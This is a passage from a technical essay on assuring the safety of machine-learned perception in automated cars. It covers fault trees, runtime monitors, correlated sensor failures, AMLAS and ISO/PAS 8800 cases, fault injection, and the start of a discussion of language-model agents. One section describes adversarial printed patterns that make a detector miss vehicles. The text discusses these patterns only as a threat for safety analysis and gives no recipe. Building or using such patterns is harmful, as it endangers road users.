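The resulting range depends on the table that converts words to numbers, and a different table would give a different range. It isn't based on counts, so it can't be read as a 95 per cent confidence interval. A Bayesian network can also start from expert guesses, but it has standard rules for updating them as observations arrive. A fuzzy tree is therefore most useful early in a project, when the team has to decide which causes in the tree to measure properly, and it can't support a claim that a probability is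 one in a million.

### Why attacks have no stable rate

All these estimates assume that the inputs a car meets do not depend on the detector's weaknesses, but an attacker can choose inputs that exploit them. Suppose a printed pattern on the back of a vehicle always makes the detector miss the vehicle, and a car would meet such a pattern by accident once in a billion approaches. The pattern adds 10⁻⁹ × 1 to the sum over cells, which is negligible beside a target of one in a million. But someone who discovers the pattern can print it and choose how often to use it. The relevant error rate under attack is therefore the highest in any cell the attacker can reach, rather than the average.

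Experiments with chosen bit flips, such as Zhao and colleagues', measure how much damage an attack can do, but not how often somebody will try one. Past records can't establish that rate either. Three million approaches without an attack may mean only that nobody had yet found the pattern or had a reason to use it. If instructions appear online, the rate can jump within days, and every car with the same weights is vulnerable at once. An update may lower the rate again until somebody finds another pattern. Car thefts have a fairly steady rate because many people commit them independently with known methods, but a new attack on a detector has no comparable history.

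An analyst can still measure how often an attempted attack succeeds under stated conditions. The team can specify what the attacker can do, for instance attach one printed sheet to a vehicle without access to the car's software, and then test how often the best pattern the team can find defeats the detector. The measured rate is only a lower limit on the probability of success, because a more skilful attacker might find a better pattern. In the fault tree, it is better to enter the attempt as an assumption than as a frequency, so that the analyst calculates the risk of a collision given that somebody attacks.

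## Can errors be stopped when their causes are unknown?

A team can use fault tolerance to keep the detector's misses from affecting braking, even when it cannot explain why the detector misses some vehicles or predict how often an attacker will make it do so. If a radar reports an object in the lane and the detector's list is empty, the car can slow down without anyone knowing whether the cause is a broken processor, low sun, a printed pattern or too few trailers in the training data.

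Fault tolerance does require the team to know what form the errors take, how long they last and how much time the car has left when a monitor reports one. Burton lists several kinds of measure for use during operation, which interrupt the chain from fault to hazard at different points.

| Measure | Link it breaks | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | triggering condition to output error | misses in images that resemble the training data |
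| Confidence estimates | output error to tracker | confident mistakes, and vehicles that leave no trace in the output |
| Plausibility checks over time | output error to planner | a vehicle the detector never reports |
| Second sensor or algorithm | output error to planner | vehicles that both channels miss |
| Lower speed | output error to failure, and hazard to harm | errors that outlast the extra time |

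Confidence estimates are useful because a detector usually computes many candidate detections and reports only those above a threshold. If the trailer is a candidate with a confidence of 0.4 and the threshold is 0.7, the planner could still slow down for it. But the confidence has to match how often the detector is right. One remedy in Burton's table is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant to produce this match. The match holds only on average. Suppose the detector reports 1,000 objects with a confidence of 0.8, and 800 of these reports are correct. If 990 of the objects are cars and 10 are trailers, it could be right about 797 cars and only 3 trailers.

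A plausibility check can flag a missed detection because a vehicle can't vanish from the lane in a twentieth of a second. It catches scattered misses well, but it can't catch a trailer that the detector never found, because that trailer was never on the detector's list. A second channel can supply the missing detection.

Lower speed gives the other measures more time and makes a collision less severe, but it doesn't detect anything. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends slowing down when a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, because moving closer may allow the car to recognise it. The car must detect the object first, however. A rule to slow down in fog has a similar weakness if a learned component has to recognise the fog. A permanent speed limit avoids this problem but makes journeys slower in good conditions.

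### How much do input monitors catch?

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tested three monitors on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational design domain. The second compared simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with the training data. The third looked for unusual values inside the network. The network made an error in about 20 per cent of the 2,212 test images, under a strict standard that counted even a poorly placed runway outline as an error. The table gives the share of all images each monitor rejected and the share of errors it caught, both calculated from the published results.

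| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | 21% | 23% |
| Unfamiliar images | 19% | 20% |
| Unusual values inside the network | 11% | 20% |
| All three together | 41% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have about the same figure in both columns. The first two monitors did little better. Only the third caught errors at a rate clearly above chance, and even with all three in use, half the errors got through. The monitors also rejected correct results in 31 per cent of all images. At the motorway car's 20 images a second, that would be about six false alarms every second. The paper concludes that false alarms on this scale rule out deployment in safety-critical systems.

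The monitor for unfamiliar images did better when the researchers degraded the pictures, but not reliably. With light random noise, it caught every error, but only because it rejected almost every image. With a medium "frosted" blur, it rejected 19 per cent of the images and caught about 16 per cent of the errors, slightly worse than rejecting images at random.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, studied a more directly dangerous error, a detector that misses people. They called an image unsafe if the detector missed at least one person in it, and measured how often a monitor gave a random unsafe image a higher alarm score than a random safe one. Three methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs achieved between 52 and 54 per cent, where guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor achieved 93 per cent. It compares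 the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose vision network, and was trained on images labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone.

At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the images this monitor accepted, compared with 64.3 per cent in all images. The gain was smaller on unfamiliar kinds of picture. The share rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent in rain, snow and fog, and from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent on average across six kinds of picture, including cartoons and sketches. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85 per cent for both familiar and unfamiliar kinds, which contradicts its results.

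Unfamiliar-input monitors give these poor results because unfamiliarity is an unreliable sign that a network will make an error. A familiar scene can be hard, for instance when a parked van half hides a pedestrian, and a network can handle many unfamiliar scenes correctly. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to recognise unfamiliar inputs were generally worse at predicting failures.

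Many of these monitors are also unreliable at recognising unfamiliarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that some measure uncertainty and others measure how unusual the network's internal values are, neither of which is the same as unfamiliarity. They find that larger models and more data do not remove the problem. According to the National Academies report, networks also learn only the features they need for their training task. If the detector never needed to register a low, flat shape to tell vehicles from road, a flatbed trailer may produce much the same internal values as an empty road, leaving nothing unusual for the monitor to detect. Engineers can test a monitor on known objects that are new to the detector, but they can't check before deployment whether those objects represent the ones the car will meet.

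Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor shows that knowledge of errors can be useful even when their causes are unknown. But the monitor needed tens of thousands of labelled images, and because it is also a learned component, it has insufficiencies of its own.

### Coverage for each class of error

A single coverage figure can hide the errors that matter most. Burton therefore requires a team to show diagnostic coverage separately for each class of error:

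OTₖ ≥ DCₖ for every class k

OTₖ is the share of errors in class k that the measures catch in tests, and DCₖ is the share they must catch for the whole system to meet its acceptance criterion.

Suppose the motorway car's detector makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 approaches to a stationary vehicle. In 90 per cent of these cases the error is sporadic, meaning that the detector finds the vehicle and then loses it several times. In the other 10 per cent it is persistent, and the detector doesn't report the vehicle at all until too late. A check over time catches 99 per cent of the sporadic errors. It has little to work with in the persistent cases and catches 20 per cent of them. The rate of errors that get through is:

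10⁻³ × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 10⁻³ × 0.089 = 8.9 × 10⁻⁵

A team that applied the 99 per cent figure to all errors would expect a rate of 10⁻⁵, but the true rate is about nine times that. Persistent errors make up 10 per cent of all errors but 90 per cent of those that get through. Even a perfect check for sporadic errors would only reduce the rate to 8 × 10⁻⁵, whereas adding a radar that raised the coverage of persistent errors to 90 per cent would reduce it to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵.

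The average coverage in this example is 91.1 per cent, but that figure depends on the mix of errors. On a route with more flatbed trailers, persistent errors might make up 30 per cent of the total, and the average coverage would fall to 75 per cent even though the check worked exactly as before. To recalculate the average for a new route, the team needs separate coverage figures for each kind of error.

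A team can define the classes by output, such as "the detector never reports the vehicle", and count such cases without knowing their causes. But it must think of the class and find enough examples to test. To support a claim of 99 per cent coverage, it needs about 300 independent errors of that class, and the check must catch all of them. Persistent errors occur once in 10,000 approaches here, so collecting 300 on the road would take about three million approaches. The team could instead delete vehicles from the detector's output, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima did. That works for a check that uses only the output, but testing a monitor that examines the image or the network's internal values requires real misses.

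An alarm also has to change what the car does. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which presents a safety system for automated driving, describes a test in which animals cross the road. A monitor based on the driving system's uncertainty raised no alarm. A monitor based on rules for safe distances requested braking, but the software that chooses between plans scored the original plan higher and kept it. Both cars hit the animals. These are selected examples from a paper promoting a rival method, so they don't indicate how often such failures happen. They do show why the assurance model needs separate entries for the alarm and the car's response to it.

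### Two channels that fail together

A second channel is the most obvious protection against persistent misses, but its value depends on whether it misses the same vehicles as the first. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) calculates that, in its most favourable case, using two subsystems with independent errors cuts the testing needed from 1.5 trillion images to 52 million. The paper also examines what happens if the errors are not independent.

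Software engineers faced this problem long before learned components. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts the best-known test of the idea, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. Separately written programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training tend to misread a specification in similar ways. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already shown in theory that writing programs separately does not guarantee independent failures.

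The reason is that some inputs are hard for every version, as low sun was for both cameras in the earlier example. But two channels can also fail together less often than independent channels would. Suppose the team replaces the second camera with a channel that is unaffected by low sun but has trouble in a different 2 per cent of approaches. As before, each channel misses half the vehicles in its own hard approaches and 1 in 1,000 in the rest. They then miss the vehicle together in only about 2 × 10⁻⁵ of approaches, roughly a sixth of the figure for independent channels. So the team should look for a second channel that has difficulty with different inputs, which a different supplier or network design doesn't guarantee.

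Two learned channels may share training data, labelling mistakes, or the publicly available network they started from. Using a different sensor for each channel removes some of these links, but a vehicle hidden behind a lorry is hard to detect with either a camera or lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) tested such a pair in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same recorded drives and noted which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The next table compares the number of objects both detectors missed with the number expected if their misses were independent, calculated from the product of their separate miss rates.

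| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Cars | 42.6% | 28.3% | 12.1% | 23.0% |
| Trucks | 50.6% | 29.3% | 14.8% | 26.4% |
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |

Distance accounts for some of the excess, because both detectors do badly on far-away objects. But even within 10 metres, joint misses are almost twice as common as they would be if the detectors missed objects independently. The sensors partly complement each other. The camera alone found 16.8 per cent of traffic cones but only 2.9 per cent of trucks, while the lidar alone found 24.2 per cent of trucks.

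The high miss rates are measured at single moments rather than over a car's whole approach to an object. They include distant and hidden objects, and they also count a detection as a miss if it is too far from the object's true position. Cao and colleagues point out that the proportions change with the choice of detectors. A car maker therefore can't copy the excess from this table into its own fault tree.

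Language models show similar dependence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), majority votes among programs written by language models achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would give. For all twelve models tested, adding programs from other models helped more than adding more from the same model. Redundancy can therefore be worthwhile without independence, as Les Hatton also found for programs written by people, but a calculation that assumes independence will overstate the benefit.

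*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes statistical models with and without dependence between sensors. For two channels with the same miss rate p, dependence adds one term:

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same vehicles. If p is 1 in 1,000, a correlation of only 0.01 makes joint misses 11 times as common as they would be if the misses were independent. Cao and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.16 for objects within 10 metres and 0.40 overall. These values may not apply to much rarer failures, but there is little reason to expect a correlation of zero.

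Recorded drives may also leave out some shared causes. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that public data on difficult conditions mostly cover weather and contain few calibration, software or combined faults. They cite separate studies in which heat gradually disturbed the calibration of lidar and of radar, so a hot day might affect both. Their open-source toolkit can add 94 kinds of fault to camera, lidar and radar recordings, so a team can test such combinations. They also warn that software that combines data from several sensors can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. The car then seems to work normally while it depends on a single channel.

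A team can measure the dependence directly by collecting the approaches in which the camera channel missed the vehicle and checking how often the radar channel missed it too. If the radar found the vehicle in all of 29 independent cases, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the radar's miss rate in such cases is below about 10 per cent. If the camera misses 1 vehicle in 1,000, collecting those cases takes roughly 29,000 approaches and supports a joint miss rate of about 1 in 10,000. Independence would require the radar to miss only 1 in 1,000 of the vehicles the camera misses, and showing this would take about 3,000 camera misses, or three million approaches. A modest claim about the radar therefore needs far less data than a claim of independence. Retraining the detector changes which vehicles it misses, so the team then has to check the radar against the new misses.

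## How is the model used and checked in an assurance case?

When the team measures how often the radar finds vehicles that the camera misses, it gets evidence about one link in the chain. To argue that the whole car is acceptably safe, the team has to make a claim about every link and support each one with evidence about that link.

For each arrow in the causal model, the team can claim that the first event is rare, or that something usually stops it from causing the second. The table follows one branch for the motorway car, from the hazard to the training data. The figures are illustrative.

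| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detections stop the car from braking for a stationary vehicle in at most 1 of 10,000 approaches | the claims below | a year without accidents in a small test fleet |
| The car stops in time if the planner learns of the vehicle at least 62.5 metres away | braking tests at 25 metres per second | the detector's accuracy |
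| The planner learns of it in time unless the detector omits it from more than 50 images in a row and the radar misses it too | omissions injected into the detector's output | a review of the detector's training |
| The radar finds at least 9 in 10 of the vehicles that the detector omits for that long | recorded approaches with such omissions | the radar's miss rate over all approaches |
| The detector omits a vehicle for that long in at most 1 of 1,000 approaches | about 3,000 representative approaches without such an omission | accuracy on single images |
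| The detector finds flatbed trailers as reliably as other vehicles | tests on trailers it never saw in training | its average over all vehicles |
| The training data contain enough flatbed trailers | comparisons of detectors trained with more and fewer trailers | a count of the trailers |

The figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from multiplying 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 10. If the team is 95 per cent confident in each of those two claims, it can be at least 90 per cent confident that both are true. The last two claims give a reason to expect that the figure will also hold for trailers that were not in the tests, but they don't change the figure itself.

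Laying out the branch like this also limits the effect of bad evidence. If the radar tests turn out to be faulty, the radar claim loses its support and the top figure rises to 1 in 1,000, but the other claims are unaffected.

### AMLAS

The University of York has developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building this kind of argument for a single learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Each stage produces documents and fills in an argument pattern, a template with blanks for the project's details.

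1. **Scoping.** Engineers list the safety requirements that the car places on the component.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into properties of a trained model that somebody can measure.
3. **Data.** They state what the training and test data must contain, and check that they do.
4. **Learning.** Developers train candidate models, record the reasons for their choices and select one.
5. **Verification.** The chosen model faces data that its developers have not used.
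6. **Deployment.** Engineers check that the model still works on the car's own hardware, and plan how to monitor it in use. A smaller computer may store the weights less precisely, for example, which can make the model worse.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a detector for stop signs. In the first stage, they set three requirements for it. The detector must detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of the images taken within 80 metres of the sign. Fewer than 1 per cent of images may lead it to report a sign that isn't there, and it must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

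AMLAS deals with hazards only at this first stage, through requirements that others have already derived from them. The argument pattern records the assumption that the safety process for the whole system identified those requirements. A team can therefore complete every stage of AMLAS and still have overlooked a hazard. Paterson and colleagues say teams need to combine the method with guidance for the whole system, such as ISO 21448.

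They also report a case in which the assumption failed. A tool that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer had been through AMLAS and was in clinical use when a new hazardous condition appeared. It could classify tissue correctly but mark too little of it on the tissue map, so the developers had to go back to the hazard analysis. In another project, a tool that recommends sepsis treatments, the first two stages were a significant challenge. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the tool could contribute to them.

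Below the first stage, the trace from hazard to data is weak in several places. The stop-sign requirements are supposed to follow from the number of missed signs people would accept per 1,000 miles, but the example gives neither that number nor a calculation that leads to 95 per cent. The limit on false detections also depends on software outside the component. At 20 images a second, a rate of 1 per cent means a false stop sign every five seconds. This is tolerable only if the later software ignores isolated detections, and that claim belongs in somebody else's part of the case.

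The trace gets weaker at the second stage, where a single number replaces all three requirements. The detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This measure is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the detector's confidence threshold changes. A detector that finds 90 per cent of the signs with no false alarms, and never finds the other 10 per cent, scores 0.90. It therefore meets the new requirement despite falling short of the original 95 per cent.

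Paterson and colleagues ask developers to justify the threshold. For the 1.2-metre limit, they suggest showing that boxes too inaccurate for the 0.90 score also violate the distance limit. A safety argument needs the converse, that any detector that violates the distance limit also scores below 0.90. Otherwise a detector could pass the test and still put signs in the wrong place.

One requirement at the third stage is an equal number of training images for each type of road sign. The 95 per cent requirement does not imply equal numbers, and a sign that is hard to recognise may well need more images than the others. The open questions listed by Paterson and colleagues include how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective and how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements. The documents in an AMLAS case refer to one another at every level, but at the lower levels the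 links between them rest mostly on judgement.

### A set of documents for one detector

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British Standards Institution (BSI), applies ISO/PAS 8800, the standard on AI in road vehicles, to the same kind of traffic-sign detector. It gives a worked example of the documentation a team writes under the standard. Every safety requirement on the AI system must either trace to an outside source (a requirement on the vehicle, an assumption or a critical scenario) or address a possible cause of a functional insufficiency or a triggering condition. The causal model enters the documentation through this second kind of requirement.

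| Document | Contents in the example |
|---|---|
| Input space definition | the operational design domain, and the size and resolution of the images |
| Safety requirements | the three stop-sign requirements, and a score of 0.90 in all listed conditions |
| Dataset requirements | only British signs, equal numbers of each, every viable combination of conditions |
| Dataset evidence | about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign |
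| Development log | the choice of network, which starts from the weights of one used in a self-driving truck |
| Verification report | the selected model keeps a score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 |

Hawkins builds the argument in five fragments, and these documents supply the evidence for them. The example covers a single pass through the process and only the errors caused by functional insufficiencies. It assumes that other parts of the case deal with broken hardware and with faults in the computer that runs the model.

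Comparing the documents shows that evidence can satisfy a requirement but do little to support the claim above it. The developers adapt German images for British roads by removing signs that Britain doesn't use. All the remaining signs are then British, as the requirement demands, but any British signs that were missing from the data are still missing. The data also contain too few warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so the developers merge these into one class, which evens out the counts but adds no images.

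The requirement to cover every viable combination of conditions is hard to meet because there are so many. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, the total is 74,304, more than the number of images. Some combinations can't occur, and the developers fill gaps with artificial images, using mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. A claim about real rain then depends on how closely the generated rain resembles it, which the developers check by inspecting a random sample.

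The truck's network is another possible cause of errors. The dataset requirements describe the new images, but the detector also inherits weights trained on images that somebody else collected for the truck. Hawkins justifies reusing these weights by the similarity of the driving scenes. If the truck's developers had few images of some kind of scene, the detector could inherit that weakness, and the five dataset requirements would not reveal it.

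For verification, people who took no part in development assemble a separate set of images, including difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. The resulting haze limit of 0.5 is a setting in the test method. Someone has to convert it into something like visibility in metres before anyone can decide in which fog the car may drive. The verification is also meant to show that the detector copes with fog as well as a competent human driver, which a haze limit alone doesn't establish. The vehicle's engineers could still use the result to restrict the car to lighter fog.

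### Dangerous outputs that are correct

The stop-sign requirements cover only wrong outputs. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) examine how any output of a learned component can contribute to a hazard. They sort hazardous outputs into four hazard contribution modes, based on whether the output was accurate and whether developers could have expected it from what they saw during validation.

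| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | a lane-keeping system precisely follows old markings that a road crew has replaced | sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem farther away than it is |
| Unexpected | a drone avoids a head-on collision by banking left, as it learned to do, where the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right | a detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

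The left-hand column contains no output errors, so an FMEA that lists only failures could miss both cases. The modes also separate three limits that people easily confuse. Suppose the motorway car's planner starts to brake when the detector reports a vehicle 64.5 metres ahead, which leaves 2 metres to spare. The developers count a distance as accurate if it is within 3 metres of the truth, and the written requirement allows an error of up to 5 metres. If the detector overestimates the distance by 2.5 metres, its output is accurate, but the car hits the vehicle. An overestimate of 4 metres is inaccurate and dangerous, but still meets the requirement. The detector has formally failed only if the error exceeds 5 metres. The remedy is to derive the limit from the car's 2-metre margin.

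Smith and colleagues turn each mode into an argument pattern and work out in detail the one for outputs that are expected and accurate. One strand of this pattern supports the claim that each of the component's outputs is either harmless when accurate or blocked by the system when it crosses the safety threshold. The other supports the claim that the developers have dealt with each known cause of the mode, such as training data with no examples of removed lane markings. The team fills in the pattern again for every hazard to which the component could contribute.

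The first strand depends on the system being able to detect when an output crosses the threshold. That is doubtful for the lane markings, because a monitor that compares the car's position with the same old markings would detect no error. The conclusion of a further pattern is that the component's whole contribution is under control if all four modes are. Every hazardous output falls into one of the four, but the causes listed under them are only examples. Smith and colleagues say that their framework is incomplete and leaves out interactions between components. It could therefore miss accidents like the earlier one involving the planner's ten-image wait.

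### Trying to prove the model wrong

All these arguments are based on the causal model, so any mistakes in it carry over to them. Engineers can test the model in several ways, each of which can reveal mistakes in a different part.

Injecting errors at an interface tests the links after it. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* injected them between perception and control. In 18,356 simulated runs, a car crossed a junction without traffic lights while five other vehicles had right of way. In 9,661 of these runs, the software was set to remove, add, move or delay objects in the output of the car's perception system. The table compares the odds of a collision in these 9,661 runs with the odds in the runs without injection.

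| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
|---|---|
| A vehicle is missing | 5.2 |
| A whole region is invisible | 4.9 |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong angle | 2.5 |
| A vehicle appears that isn't there | 2.2 |
| Information arrives 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.8 |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong distance | 1.5 (uncertainty range 0.7 to 2.7) |

A causal model of this car would be wrong if it had no path from late information to a collision. The last row is weaker evidence. It does not rule out wrong distances as a cause of collisions, because the range extends to almost three times the normal odds, and these errors significantly reduced the gap between the car and the nearest vehicle.

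The ratios probably understate the effect of an error when it occurs. In half of the test settings, the software decided once per run whether to inject anything, with an average probability of 18 per cent, so about four in ten of the runs counted as injected must have contained no injected error. The figures also come from one junction and a deliberately simple controller, so another car would need its own tests. The experiment starts with the wrong output, so it can't refute claims about what causes it.

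Engineers can also compare the predicted path of an error with the path they observe, which requires a separate reference for each component. Even a perfect module for predicting where other vehicles will go produces a wrong trajectory if it receives a wrong position. *MoDitector* (2025) therefore evaluates the prediction module against trajectories that already include the perception error. Suppose that, according to the model, the motorway car's tracker bridges nine missed detections, but in a test it drops the vehicle after five. The model of the tracker is then wrong, even if the car stops in time.

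Whether an observation refutes a prediction also depends on whether the system did better or worse than predicted. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's model predicted that 16 missed detections would be safe, and their simulated car tolerated 23. That was compatible with the prediction, but a crash after 12 would have refuted it. Many tests can't refute such a prediction because they don't trace errors far enough through the system. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes work that corrupts the data from several sensors and measures the effect on perception, but doesn't follow the errors into later modules or the car's behaviour.

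Incidents in use test the model. Investigators work backwards from what the car did to its cause. If the model has no branch for that cause, a single incident shows that its branches are incomplete. A few incidents can also refute a rate. Suppose the model allows one dangerous omission in a million approaches, and the cars record two in the first 100,000. If the model's rate were correct, the chance of at least two would be only about 0.5 per cent.

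Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for autonomous systems for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They recommend regularly reviewing incident reports and hazard logs to see whether the assumed frequencies still hold. They also want cars to log enough for an investigation. If a car stores only its braking commands, investigators can't tell whether the detector missed the vehicle or the tracker deleted it. Even with good logs, a lack of incidents is weak evidence when the cars have covered few approaches, or when drivers prevent accidents and don't report them.

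Independent reviewers can find flaws in the reasoning without running any tests. In the AMLAS example, the detector must find "any stop sign" in 95 per cent of images. Hawkins's version is worded only "stop signs", which a developer could read as an average over all signs. The detector could then never detect 1 sign in 20 and still comply. Somebody who didn't write the requirement is more likely to notice this. But confirming that the conclusion follows from the claims does not show that the claims are true.

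A missing link is the hardest mistake to find in the model. One test is to give the planner a perfect list of vehicles in a simulator. If the car still hits something, at least one path to the hazard bypasses perception. The junction experiment may have had such a path, because the car crashed in about 1 of every 100 runs with no injected error. A model limited to the six injected error types would therefore have been incomplete. Adee used recordings to look for missing links, by searching for scenes that were surprising given the causal network. Either method can reveal a missing link, but links may still be missing even if both methods find nothing.

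### After retraining or a move to new roads

Retraining the detector does not change the architecture diagram, but the detector may miss different vehicles than before, so the team has to decide claim by claim what it can keep. Driving in new conditions with the old detector affects different parts of the case.

| Part of the case | Retrained detector, same roads | Same detector, now also at night |
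|---|---|---|
| Hazards and dangerous situations | keep | review, for instance for unlit vehicles |
| Braking distance | keep | keep if the speed, brakes and road grip are the same |
| Limit of 50 missing images | recalculate | recalculate |
| How the tracker and planner handle omissions | keep if the detector's output has the same form and meaning | keep for the error patterns already tested, add new ones |
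| Known weaknesses of the detector | test again | test again at night |
| Miss rate, and misses shared with the radar | measure again | measure again at night |
| Claims about the training data | update for the new images | check whether the data include enough night scenes |

The limit of 50 images depends on the brakes and on the detector first being able to find the vehicle at 125 metres. The dependence on the detector is easy to overlook. If the retrained detector can't find the vehicle until it is 110 metres away, the car has 47.5 metres to spare instead of 62.5, and the limit falls to 38 images. At night the range might be 100 metres, which would lower the limit to 30 images.

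Tools such as ACME can help to find the affected claims. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) reviews other methods, including one for a template designed for machine-learning components and one that needs people to remove false alarms. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes marking claims in advance if their evidence is not yet available or needs monitoring. After a change, the analysis starts from the marked claims. Tools can repeat the checks that take little effort, while people rework the complex or high-impact claims. These methods would flag the limit of 50 images only if somebody had recorded that it depends on the detector.

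For the detector itself, Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to show that the new version performs at least as well as the old one. Comparing only the total number of misses can hide new failures. Suppose the old detector missed 60 of 3,000 test vehicles and the new one misses 45. The new one may have found 35 of the vehicles the old one missed, but missed 20 that the old one found. If those 20 are all motorcycles, the case needs a new branch, even though the total has improved. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise warns against releasing an update just because its average benchmark score improved. It suggests targeted regression tests for minor changes, and possibly a new evaluation of the whole system when a change affects its core behaviour, its physical authority or the hazards it meets.

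Since tests may miss some effects of retraining, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest releasing the new version to a few vehicles first. Several versions may then be on the road at once, and the team has to consider how they interact. But if the old detector has a known critical flaw, keeping it in service while the team rebuilds the entire case may be more dangerous than updating it.

### Confidence that nobody has earned

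A diagram looks finished when every claim has evidence, even if it omits doubts that nobody wrote down. This can mislead the people who rely on it. Its authors usually want the system approved, so they have a reason to look for supporting evidence and stop when they have it. Templates can make this worse, because filling in the blanks feels like analysis.

The published patterns give this criticism some support. Paterson and colleagues leave out the arguments for trusting the descriptions of the system and its surroundings, to keep the diagrams clear. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit the claims that justify a step in the reasoning, though they say that a real case must include them. A claim may also be well supported but weak. In one of their examples, the automated system handed over control (a "disengagement") 110 times in 1.4 million miles, which supports a claim of at most 89 crashes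 per million miles. They give a figure of about 2 for conventional vehicles in the USA.

Their main response to the problem is to include the doubts in the diagram as defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a recording in which the radar misses a trailer. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, for instance that all the test approaches involved the same 30 vehicles. Reviewers can go further and write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and colleagues tried searching for defeaters at two workshops with outside experts.

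A defeater, which records a doubt about the argument, stays in the diagram until somebody answers it. In the template for changes to a system, the doubt about a modified learned component can remain open after new tests, because the tests may not be enough to remove it. A reader then sees an unresolved problem where an ordinary diagram would show a completed branch. Converting such doubts into a numerical level of confidence is still a research topic, and the result is often a judgement that the remaining doubts no longer matter.

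This answers only part of the criticism. Defeaters record the doubts that somebody has thought of, and a long list of resolved ones can be as reassuring as a diagram without any. It probably helps more to decide before a test which result would make the team withdraw a claim. For example, the claim that the radar finds at least 9 in 10 of the vehicles the detector omits rested on 29 cases without a miss. One miss in those 29 would raise the upper bound on the radar's miss rate from about 10 to about 15 per cent, and the team would have to withdraw the claim until it had more evidence.

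## Can the chain be drawn for general-purpose models and agents?

The assurance case for the motorway car depends on people having decided, before training began, that the car would drive on motorways in daylight and stop for vehicles in its lane. The developers of a general-purpose language model decide neither the conditions in which it will be used nor what it must do in them. Their customers use the same model to draft contracts, write stories and explain blood tests, and think of many of these uses only after its release.

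When a model has no fixed purpose, it is often unclear what counts as a failure. Suppose it invents a court ruling. A novelist who asked for one has received correct service, but a lawyer looking for a precedent has not. An analyst who doesn't know who asked for the ruling and why can't tell whether it is wrong, and so has no error to trace back to a fault.

It is just as hard to say what counts as a hazard. A command that deletes a folder does no harm when a model writes it in a programming tutorial, but it can destroy a company's records when an agent runs it. An agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions, carries them out with software tools and returns the results to the model. The danger depends on which tools the agent has and where it runs, which are not properties of the model.

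### Fixing the use first

Khlaaf proposes specifying how a model will be used before looking for hazards. The March 2023 paper discusses models such as GPT-3, which mostly wrote text and took no actions. Like ISO 21448, it defines risk by probability and severity, and it keeps the ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 definitions of error, fault and failure. One hazard it describes is a language model whose text encodes bias that harms some groups more than others. The risk is small if the model is used to write birthday cards but large if it is used to screen job applications.

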